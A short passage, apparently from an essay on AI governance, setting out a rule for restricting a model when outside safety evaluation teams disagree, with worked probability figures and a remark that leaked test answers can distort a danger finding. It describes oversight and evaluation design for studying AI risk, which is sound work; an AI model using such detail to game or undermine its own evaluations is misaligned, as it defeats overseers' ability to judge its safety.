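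The rule for conflicting results avoids a majority vote because the probability of danger can remain high even when two of three outside teams find the model safe. Starting from a prior of 10%, the probability is about 61% if the first two outside teams disagree. A safety finding from the third team would lower it only to 26%, far above the 4.8% threshold for restricting the model. But if the third team finds the model safe and also shows that leaked answers caused the other outside team's danger finding, the probability falls to about 4%, and the chair could lift the restriction.

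The weakest part of this design is that the chair still works for the company. A regulator could take over the role without changing the other steps. Anthropic suggests it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.
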